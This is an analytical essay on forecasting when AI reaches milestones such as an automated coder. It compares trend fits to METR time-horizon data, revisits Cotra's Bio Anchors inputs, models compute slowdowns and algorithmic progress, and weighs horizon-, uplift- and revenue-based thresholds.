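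The AI Futures team conceded that its published reasoning had been underdeveloped, but still thought superexponential growth deserved more weight than the original 45%. On the nanosecond example, the team replied that how easy a doubling is depends on the horizon, not the date. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. This answers the objection about the curve's shape but doesn't justify the 10% figure, and the team's later model used a range of values centred on 8%.

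Lifland's intuition from coding is that the effect becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months. In the baseline, if doublings start to get easier only at one working month, the crossing comes less than two months earlier than with a steady four-month doubling time. The same assumption has far more effect on a model with a threshold of several years.

Past data can't settle which curve to fit. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's results and got practically the same fit from both, but one gives an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The disagreement is about how difficulty rises with task length beyond the tasks anyone has tested. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why longer ones should continue the roughly straight-line relationship seen so far. If difficulty levels off for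 longer tasks, horizons will grow superexponentially even when ability improves steadily, and if it rises more steeply, their growth will slow.

In a METR research note, Thomas Kwa reports that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model could move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets how hard each doubling of the time horizon is compared with the one before. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to pin the parameter down, and his own simpler model omits it. Omitting it limits the model to one assumption about how the difficulty changes, but a modeller who includes it has to show the forecasts that other values give, not just a single best guess.

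### A boost that runs out

The faster pace since 2024 may be temporary. Much of it came with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for solving problems. Companies used very little computing power for this at first, so they could multiply the amount quickly without multiplying their total costs. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated that if the compute used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had between OpenAI's o1 and o3, it would catch up with the largest training runs perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow as well.

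This is a serious argument against simply swapping 207 days for 122, but a forecast can also use one pace and then the other. The baseline starts from a horizon that the fast period had already raised, so April 2030 is in effect the date for a boost that ended in February 2026. If the 122-day pace instead lasts until the end of 2026 and the 207-day pace then returns, the crossing is in August 2029, eight months earlier, because the gains made during the boost remain after it ends.

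Epoch expected the slowdown around spring 2026, a year after o3's release, but Anthropic showed little sign of it. METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 compared with March 2024 to October 2025, which was already part of the fast era. According to Infobae, METR was sure that faster growth in computing power did not cause this speed-up, and attributed most of it, with wide uncertainty, to AI help. But METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case the comparison exaggerates the change.

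These readings are volatile because the window is short. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, only six weeks before METR's report. In the spring, Todd thought the most likely explanations for Claude Mythos, which represented about six months' progress in two months on Anthropic's index, were a fluke or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times larger, and no company can repeat that increase every two months. The continued gains since then make a pure fluke less plausible, but they do not show how long the new pace will last.

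Data from ordinary work show a slower trend than benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's staff use the company's models. The length of real tasks that the models completed at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either those forecasts or AI 2027 implied. Real tasks are the ones that matter for a milestone such as automated research, so if the gap keeps widening, a slope from benchmarks will give dates that are too early.

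However, four months at one company is a very short window, so the data are noisy. Staff may also give better models messier work, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. To use a trend in real work in place of METR's, a modeller would need a fixed set of tasks, or at least a record of how the mix of tasks changed.

### Curves that level off

An S-curve, or sigmoid, grows almost exponentially at first, then more slowly, and finally approaches a ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where absolute growth peaks, was 6 June 2025, which would mean that the fastest growth was already over.

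The result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its logarithm. The models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 all had horizons of a few minutes or less, so on the raw scale an error of half an hour on a recent model outweighs all the progress between them. The curve therefore depends mainly on a few models from 2025. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues say the comparison is unfair because the two methods minimise different things and both are tested on the data used to fit them.

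A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. This curve's inflection point is in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of one and a half to two hours on METR's original suite, so it must level off between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about twelve hours. Every exponential trend ends eventually, but it may continue well after someone fits a sigmoid to it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses this case as a warning, alongside official forecasts that kept predicting a levelling-off in solar power that didn't come.

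Ge and colleagues also offer a more interesting version, in which the horizon is a product of two technologies:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here *b* is the ability of the base model and *r* the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. Each follows its own S-curve over the release date *d*. Their fit puts the inflection point in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. They prove that a product of several such curves, with inflection points spaced out in time, can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. An apparent exponential could therefore be a series of technologies, each taking over as the previous one levels off, in which case the trend continues only if another arrives.

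This version stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so a single strong model in February didn't refute it. Anthropic's continued gains through October count against the predicted timing, at least on well-defined tasks. Even if that timing is wrong, the choice between extending the exponential and predicting a plateau still depends on whether there will be more breakthroughs as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues leave that question open and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to replace them.

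For a forecaster with no view on the causes, Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law, under which a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. The chance that a trend of age *a* survives another *s* years is then *a*/(*a* + *s*). Dating the AI trend from 2019 gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years. The fast trend was about two years old in February 2026, and the baseline depends on it lasting another two and a half years, which has a chance of about 45%. The seven-year trend has a 63% chance of lasting until its own crossing in April 2030. The result therefore depends on when the modeller thinks the trend began. A trend that ends may also just as well speed up as slow down.

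### Fitting several curves and weighting them

No single curve warrants full confidence, so the forecast should use several. At least one should bend upwards, one should be straight and one should level off, because leaving a curve out gives it a weight of zero. The modeller should then test each curve as Epoch did, by fitting it to data up to a past date and predicting what followed. They should measure the errors in doublings so that the newest models don't outweigh the rest.

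A simple rule gives curve *i* a weight proportional to *p*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ², where *p*ᵢ is how plausible the modeller found the curve beforehand and *e*ᵢ is its typical error on data not used to fit it. Suppose the four curves below seemed equally plausible and had the errors listed, which are invented.

| Curve | Error in doublings | Weight | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, 207 days | 1.0 | 10% | April 2030 |
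| Steady, 122 days | 0.5 | 40% | July 2028 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter, from 4 months | 0.5 | 40% | November 2027 |
| S-curve with a ceiling below 2,000 hours | 1.0 | 10% | Never |

Past accuracy can't distinguish between curves that match so far but diverge later. In February 2026, a trend that keeps doubling every four months has the same record as one that slows to doubling every 207 days at the end of 2026. The modeller therefore has to use other arguments to divide the 40% between them, and has to say so. An even split puts 20% on July 2028 and 20% on August 2029. The median of the whole set is then July 2028, with a 40% chance that the horizon is still below 2,000 hours at the end of 2028.

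Each curve also needs its own range of dates, based on the uncertainty in its slope and starting value, which would spread these few dates into a continuous distribution. A curve that predicts well over six months may not predict well over four years, so the test is worth repeating at twelve months to see whether the weights change. The modeller should publish each curve's date next to the median. A mean date can't be calculated, because the forecast includes a 10% chance of "never".

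## Projecting computing power, algorithms and spending

Some models extrapolate the causes of AI progress, because a curve fitted to past results doesn't show whether those causes will last. The causes are how much money companies spend on training, how much computing power each dollar buys, and how efficiently algorithms use that computing power. The product of these three is called effective compute. The forecast date is the year when a developer can afford the effective compute the milestone requires.

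Ajeya Cotra used this method in her 2020 biological anchors report (Bio Anchors), written at the funder Open Philanthropy. Its dates now look late to most forecasters, and Cotra was open enough about her inputs that others could trace what went wrong.

### How Bio Anchors reached 2050

Cotra began by asking how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of that year, had taken about 10²³ FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. She based her estimates for transformative AI on six comparisons with biology, which *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) summarises. One uses the computation a person's brain performs during childhood, and another uses all the computation evolution performed on the way to humans. Three start from the computing power of a human brain and differ in how much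 computation each useful piece of training data requires. The sixth uses the size of the human genome.

She gave each comparison a weight and, as Epoch AI explains, left 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. The combined estimate ranged from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

Then she projected what a developer could afford:

$$\text{affordable effective compute} = \text{spending} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

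Each factor was projected along a single path. The price of computation, for instance, was assumed to halve every 2.5 years for 50 years. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is then the probability that it requires less compute than the amount projected for that year. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the original result as a roughly 15% chance by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Epoch AI's review puts the tenth percentile at 2031 and the chance of a date after 2100 at 22%.

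### The inputs that were too slow

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

Most of the gap came from algorithms. Cotra expected their efficiency to grow 1.3-fold a year, but it grew about 3-fold. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, while her inputs imply about 2.8-fold. Her projections of spending and hardware prices were close, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres, but she did not account for training runs getting longer.

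A simplified version of the model shows how far each correction moves the date. In this version, the milestone needs 10¹² times GPT-3's effective compute, about the distance implied by the retrospective. Cotra's inputs imply that spending roughly doubles every year, which can't continue for decades because spending would outgrow the economy. The last column therefore stops spending growth after 15 years, while hardware prices and algorithms keep improving. The 15-year figure is invented, chosen to put the uncorrected date near Cotra's.

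| Growth rates used | Steady growth throughout | Spending stops growing after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2042 | 2051 |
| Physical compute corrected | 2038 | 2043 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2033 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 2032 | 2032 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress removes almost all of the error, because the model then reaches the threshold before spending reaches its limit. The retrospective reaches the same conclusion about the real report. Underestimating how fast the inputs grow causes especially large errors in a model with a spending limit, because it pushes the crossing into the years when growth is slower.

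In the real report, Cotra also capped the total gain from algorithms at between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold, depending on the biological comparison. At threefold a year, a thousandfold gain takes little more than six years, so anyone who corrects the rate has to reconsider the cap as well.

John Crox came closest to a full recalculation in 2025, when he put Epoch's data into Tom Davidson's successor to Bio Anchors, which accounts for AI speeding up research. According to the retrospective, the new numbers moved that model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to 2030. The growth rates account for only about half of that change, bringing the date to late 2034. The rest came from a guess that is much harder to check than a growth rate. Crox assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the compute needed for full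 automation.

These comparisons show that Cotra's assumed growth rates were too low, but not that transformative AI will arrive before 2050. The retrospective compares her date with what forecasters expect now, and they could be wrong too. The corrected dates in the table also depend on physical compute continuing to grow 3.6-fold a year until 2032, when it would be nearly three million times GPT-3's.

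### What Cotra could have known

Cotra took her rate for algorithms mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured the computation each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model. The newest needed 44 times less, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency rose 1.7-fold a year.

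Cotra slowed this to a halving every two to three and a half years. She argued that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow image benchmark, but not for a transformative AI that didn't exist yet. In the simplified model with a spending limit, keeping the paper's rate gives 2041 instead of 2051. More than half of the algorithmic error therefore came from her adjustment, and the rest came from the data.

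Cotra's adjustment was a reasonable judgement in 2020, and she said that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way. According to the retrospective, later research found that the apparent pace of algorithmic progress varies tenfold depending on whether the task is easy or hard. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few gains left, while work on the strongest models still offered many. Cotra could not have looked up that result in 2020, so the error in the step from 1.7 to 3.0 became visible only later.

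Cotra could have allowed for error in her forecast of algorithmic progress. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on the subject than on any other main part of the model, yet she used one fixed path for each comparison instead of a range. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes this its main objection, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also raised it. The published spread of dates reflected uncertainty about the compute needed but hardly any about how fast compute would grow and algorithms would improve. If Cotra had given threefold progress even a one-in-five chance, the simplified model would have put a fifth of the probability on 2033. Her published report gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as today's typical median.

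Wider ranges would have helped more than the slower trends some critics wanted. The same 2022 comment argued that hardware prices would halve every three to four years, not every 2.5, and that similar caution might apply to algorithms. Both changes would have made the forecast date even later. One reply pointed out that greater uncertainty also makes early dates more likely, and that specialised AI chips could get cheaper faster than chips in general.

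Another weakness, visible from the start, was Cotra's estimate that AI was some 300 times less efficient than the brain. She had based it partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays the commenter David Schneider-Joseph's point that most of these comparisons would have given a similar figure 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence of how advanced algorithms were in 2020. At her growth rate, a 300-fold error in the requirement moves the date by about four and a half years, though it isn't clear whether this estimate was too high or too low.

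Cotra spent most of her time on the compute needed, which affects the forecast only through its logarithm, and little on the growth rates, which are outside the logarithm. A thousandfold error in the compute needed shifts the forecast by 5.4 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and by only 2.9 years if it grows 10.7-fold. The retrospective reports that dropping every comparison except the most plausible one barely changes the result. nostalgebraist had noticed that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two weak inputs. He concentrated on Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power per dollar, and mentioned algorithms almost in passing.

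When Cotra announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of its inputs were poorly constrained and asked people not to spread its key graphs without context. Readers who took only the median from her work missed that warning.

### Why algorithmic progress is hard to measure

Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers measure how much better AI has become, subtract what extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do this with METR's time horizon:

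$$g_A = \frac{g_Y}{\varepsilon} - g_C$$

Here *g*_A, *g*_Y and *g*_C are the yearly growth rates, in natural logarithms, of algorithmic efficiency, the time horizon and training compute. The elasticity *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it at 0.454 from two families of open models, in which algorithms stay nearly the same while compute varies.

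They found that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 37-fold. The interval is so wide because the formula is sensitive to the doubling time. If compute grows fourfold a year, the baseline's 207-day doubling time gives a 3.7-fold improvement, while Kokotajlo's 122-day doubling time gives 24-fold. Gains from any compute missing from the data, such as compute for reinforcement learning, also count as better algorithms.

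Part of the disagreement between published estimates arises because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 3-fold a year | Fall in the cost of developing a model of given ability, from better training techniques and data |
| About 6-fold a year | Fall in the training compute needed for a given score on a combined set of benchmarks |
| 16- to 60-fold a year | Fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that leading models already have |

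Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the threefold figure. The highest range describes catching up with an existing model, which is easier than reaching a milestone first because a company can train a smaller model on the existing one's answers. The first developer to reach a milestone has no stronger model to copy.

A forecast of first arrival should therefore start from the lower figures, with a wide range around them. The catch-up range suits a forecast of when other developers can afford the same capability. Using the 60-fold figure to forecast first arrival would give a date that is far too early.

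### Cautious inputs multiply

Bio Anchors had one large error and several smaller ones in the same direction. Small errors alone can seriously distort a forecast. Suppose spending on training grows 2.65-fold a year, FLOP per dollar 1.35-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows about 10.7-fold. If a careful modeller lowers each factor by 10%, to 2.39, 1.22 and 2.7, each still looks reasonable, but the projected growth in effective compute falls to about 7.8-fold a year.

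After ten years, the modeller's figure for effective compute is 24 times too low. The effect on the date is milder, because the date depends on the logarithm:

$$\text{years to threshold} = \frac{\log(\text{required increase})}{\log g_1 + \log g_2 + \log g_3}$$

For a 10¹²-fold increase, lowering one of the factors *g* by 10% delays the forecast date by six and a half months, and lowering all three delays it by 21 months. If the errors were independent and as likely to be high as low, the typical combined error would be about 11 months. Underestimating all three factors by 10% nearly doubles that error and makes the forecast date too late. A spending limit can lengthen the delay further.

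Modellers can correct this by using a median for each input instead of a conservative value, and by reflecting their caution in the range around it. They then draw many complete sets of inputs and calculate a date from each. Inputs that tend to move together should also do so in the draws. Investment during a boom pays for researchers and experiments as well as chips, so fast growth in spending and fast progress in algorithms will often coincide. Drawing the two independently makes both very early and very late dates look too unlikely.

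### When compute grows more slowly

A modeller can also err by assuming that compute will keep growing at its past rate. Whitfill and colleagues calculate what a slowdown would do to the time horizon, using two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*Y* is the 50% horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so *AC* is effective compute. *E* is the compute researchers use for experiments. The exponent *β* sets how much harder new ideas become to find, and *λ* sets how much extra experiments help.

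Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. That rate stays constant only if *A*^*β* grows as fast as *E*^*λ*, so in the long run algorithms grow at *λ*/*β* times the rate of experimental compute. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at the rate *g*, the horizon's growth rate is

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

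Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means that *ε* was constant. If *ε* stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Slower compute growth slows progress in two ways, because training runs grow more slowly and so does the supply of experiments that lead to better algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues then use OpenAI's spending forecast, as reported by *The Information* in September 2025. In that forecast, compute growth follows its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. As a result, a one-month horizon at 50% success is projected for 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it is projected seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longest for long horizons and high success rates because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after the slowdown.

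The baseline faces the same risk. If compute growth halves at the start of 2028 and the horizon's growth rate halves with it, the horizon reaches the threshold in July 2032 instead of April 2030. With a 122-day doubling time, the date moves only from July 2028 to February 2029, because most of the doublings come before the slowdown. A chip or power shortage later in the decade would therefore cause a shorter delay in a forecast that uses the faster recent trend.

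The evidence for proportionality is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, where the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude, but flattens somewhat at the top of that range. When they allowed for diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven, so their main forecast may understate the effect of a slowdown.

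The forecast may also overstate it, because the model leaves out research labour. In the model, AI researchers cannot speed up algorithmic progress without more compute, no matter how many a company has or how good they are. This rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, and Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such a takeoff begins.

They also tried adding human researchers to the model, using the 1.6-fold annual growth in their number at OpenAI. Halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the effect is small only because staff numbers grow slowly. With their parameters, if compute had been growing fourfold a year, research labour growing nearly sevenfold a year would cancel the slowdown.

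Anthropic's recent speed-up also doesn't fit well with strict proportionality, because METR was sure that faster compute growth did not cause it. But METR measured the speed-up on a capabilities index, not on the time horizon.

Chip supply showed no slowdown in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters, to the equivalent of two million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and a more powerful model accounted for the rest of the increase. These figures are weak evidence of a trend because they cover one supplier over one quarter, and no company can double its output every three months for long.

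These shipments also don't test the forecast, because its slowdown starts around 2028. Chips can't be used until a data centre has the electricity to run them, so shipments can keep rising for a while after power has become the limit. For the years from 2028, a modeller should replace OpenAI's 2025 forecast with current spending plans and check them against the data centres and power connections under construction. Whitfill and colleagues' web tool converts any compute path into a path for the time horizon. Running it with and without a slowdown gives a range for this part of the forecast, but both runs leave out any speed-up from AI research labour.

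## Setting the capability level that counts as arrival

The baseline counts a 2,000-hour horizon as arrival. Doubling that threshold delays the date by only one doubling time, but modellers usually combine several stricter requirements, such as longer tasks, fewer failures and coverage of every kind of work. Each requirement multiplies the horizon needed. At the baseline's pace, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in spring 2028, and a one-year horizon at 99% success arrives in August 2034.

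### The effect that the date is for

A threshold is too demanding if the effect people need warning of comes before AI reaches it. Someone preparing for a takeoff needs to know when AI will start to speed up AI research substantially, and that speedup doesn't require an AI that can argue in court or run a hospital. A model that defines arrival as the point when AI can do every job will therefore give a date after the takeoff has begun.

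The same thing can happen within AI research. Kwa's simpler model forecasts the date when AI does 99% of AI research and development. On his assumptions, that much automation speeds up research labour by as much as a hundredfold, but 50% automation is enough to double its speed. If the ratio of automated to unautomated work doubles every five months, going from 50% to 99% takes 33 months. Kwa's title states the 99% threshold, so it shouldn't mislead readers, but a regulator who wants inspectors in place before research speeds up needs the date of 50% automation.

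The narrower threshold, automating AI research, can't be reached later than the broader one, because AI research is one of the jobs the broader one covers. Some people doubt that it will be reached much earlier, because research is as messy as other office work and may be just as hard to automate. If so, the two thresholds could be reached at the same time.

A threshold can also be set too low. An automated coder might write all of a company's software without having the ideas that make the next model better. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security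 Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components. If progress depends mainly on ideas, a timeline model that starts the takeoff when the automated coder arrives will date it too early.

### Longer tasks and fewer failures

In an April 2026 report with colleagues, Kokotajlo said he had lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or a little over six months at four months per doubling. His median date moved by about a year and a half in the same update, so the new threshold accounts for roughly a third of the shift, or less if later doublings are quicker.

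Kokotajlo's reason is a judgement about how useful one model seemed, and there isn't much better evidence. Nobody has seen an automated coder, so its horizon can't be measured. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness of their original method and doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to the milestone.

Requiring a horizon of several years is hard to defend if we take that length literally, because few engineers spend three years on one undivided task. Companies split large projects into pieces that take days or weeks, and check each piece before building on it. AI that could handle those pieces could work the same way, although someone would still have to divide up the project and keep the design coherent. A better reason to require a long horizon is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones, so an AI with a one-year horizon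 on benchmarks may have a much shorter horizon on real work.

Raising the required success rate can delay the date even more. The delays below come from extending the same success curve, assuming the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, a ratio in the middle of METR's 2025 range.

| Required success rate | How much shorter the horizon is | Delay at 207 days per doubling | Delay at 4 months per doubling |
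|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same | None | None |
| 80% | 5 times | 16 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 13 times | 25 months | 15 months |
| 99% | About 200 times | 52 months | 31 months |

The last row goes far beyond what METR's tasks can test, because a few flawed tasks would keep even a perfect model below 99%. It also sets a standard that people don't meet, since they often fail METR's long tasks. The fair requirement for an automated coder is to succeed as often as the engineers it would replace do on the same work.

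High reliability matters less when failures are easy to spot. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But failures are often hard to spot. According to METR's *Notes* in March 2026, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. A modeller who counts on retries therefore has to account for the work of finding out which attempt succeeded.

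### Upper bounds used as best guesses

A forecaster can also set the threshold too high by treating an estimate of the most that AI could need as an estimate of what it will need. It would be easy to make this mistake with Epoch AI's *The Direct Approach* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), which estimates the compute needed to train a language model whose output a judge couldn't tell from a person's, even over a text as long as a scientific paper.

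Developers train language models to predict the next token, and a model's loss is its average prediction error. Part of the loss would remain even for a perfect predictor, because people's writing is partly unpredictable. The rest, called the reducible loss, shrinks as training compute grows. It also equals the average evidence that one token of human writing gives an ideal judge that a person wrote it and the model didn't. The evidence adds up over a text, so a judge who wants odds of *R* to one needs about

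$$k \approx \frac{\ln R}{L(C)-L_\infty}$$

tokens, where *L*(*C*) is the loss after training with compute *C*, and *L*∞ is the part that never goes away. With a reducible loss of 0.01 and odds of 100 to one, the judge needs about 460 tokens, or less than a page. To hold out for ten times as long, the model needs a tenth of the reducible loss. If that loss falls in proportion to *C* to the power −0.15, a plausible figure for language models, this takes nearly five million times as much compute.

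The resulting estimate is an upper bound because a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person. If nobody can tell a model's research papers from a scientist's, however long they study them, the model can presumably do that part of a scientist's work. But another model might do the work just as well in a style that readers immediately recognize as a machine's. Other training methods, such as reinforcement learning, might also produce the ability with far less compute than imitation.

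The bound assumes that the loss will keep falling as it has so far, and that the training text contains enough of what the work involves, including steps that people seldom write down. If either assumption is wrong, the true requirement could be higher than the bound.

Suppose the upper bound on the effective compute required is a million times what is available today, and effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. A modeller who treats the bound as the requirement gets a date 5.8 years away. If today's compute is known to be too little and every order of magnitude up to the bound is equally likely, the median is 2.9 years away. Allowing a 10% chance that the requirement exceeds the bound moves the median to 3.2 years. Equal likelihood is a much weaker assumption than putting all the probability at the top of the range.

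### Uplift and revenue as alternatives

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI Futures Model, added two ways to set the threshold in August 2026. The one its forecasters prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so uplift minus one measures the help itself. Their simple version assumes that this quantity grows exponentially:

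$$\text{months remaining} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{needed}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

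This method sets the threshold in the same unit as the effect of interest, and it doesn't require an estimate of how many hours of work an automated coder can do in one go. Forecasters also disagree less about this threshold. The full AI Futures Model has a median threshold of 32 instead of 20, which would delay the date by less than four months. By comparison, choosing a three-year horizon instead of a one-month horizon delays the date by 21 months at a four-month doubling time.

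Subtracting one also makes sense under Kwa's formula, in which automating a fraction *f* of the work gives an uplift of 1/(1 − *f*). Uplift minus one is then *f*/(1 − *f*), the ratio of automated to unautomated work. An uplift of 2 means AI does half the work, and an uplift of 20 means it does 95%. If uplift minus one grows exponentially, the automated share rises quickly through the middle of the range and slows as it approaches 100%.

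The starting value is now the weak point. Small errors in it matter a great deal if AI helps only slightly so far, but hardly matter if AI already helps a lot.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | September 2028 |
| Uplift now 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 1.04 | April 2030 |

All three alternative starting values come from evidence that Lifland and colleagues discuss. The value of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and a METR study gave a range of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low. With this method, researchers argue about the present, which they can at least try to measure, instead of about what a milestone requires.

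One survey comes very close to the definition of the automated coder milestone. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Once the milestone is reached, the answer for software engineers would be all of them. The question is hypothetical, and people might choose differently if colleagues really had to leave, but repeating the survey would track progress towards the milestone without converting from hours.

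The second alternative uses AI companies' revenue. It also needs a threshold, the revenue that a leading company would have when the automated coder arrives, but fast revenue growth limits how far a wrong guess moves the forecast date. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace, a threefold error in the required revenue moves the date by about six months. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips, and it lags behind capability because customers take time to adopt new tools. A company that kept its best coding system for its own staff might reach the milestone without any effect on its sales.

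Lifland and colleagues found that methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave quite similar dates, and were somewhat encouraged by this. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs, but the same three forecasters chose them and fed each method into the same model of effective compute. After weighting the methods, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, all assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

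### Benchmark hours and real work

Data from inside AI companies suggest that today's systems are much further from any horizon threshold than benchmarks imply. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that AI completes real research tasks 80% of the time when they are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. He also estimates these horizons from the ECI, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. This gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times too long, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times too long.

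A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. If the same gap applies to the baseline's 50% horizon, the crossing moves from July 2028 to March 2030 with the four-month doubling time, and from April 2030 to February 2033 with the 207-day one. This correction is larger than most of those that make the date earlier.

Naam recognises that a constant gap between benchmark and real-work horizons would delay the date by a fixed amount, but he argues that the gap is growing. If benchmark horizons double every four months and the gap doubles every year, real-work horizons double only every six months, and the crossing moves to April 2032.

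OpenAI reports in its summary of results that from March to October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The summary doesn't give a 16-minute horizon. That figure is Naam's, and it includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. His figure for Google comes from a chart of a single period, so it can't show whether the gap there is growing.

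OpenAI's four percentages allow a rough check on the growth. Treating each range as a task at its geometric midpoint and drawing METR's type of success curve through the two points for each month gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

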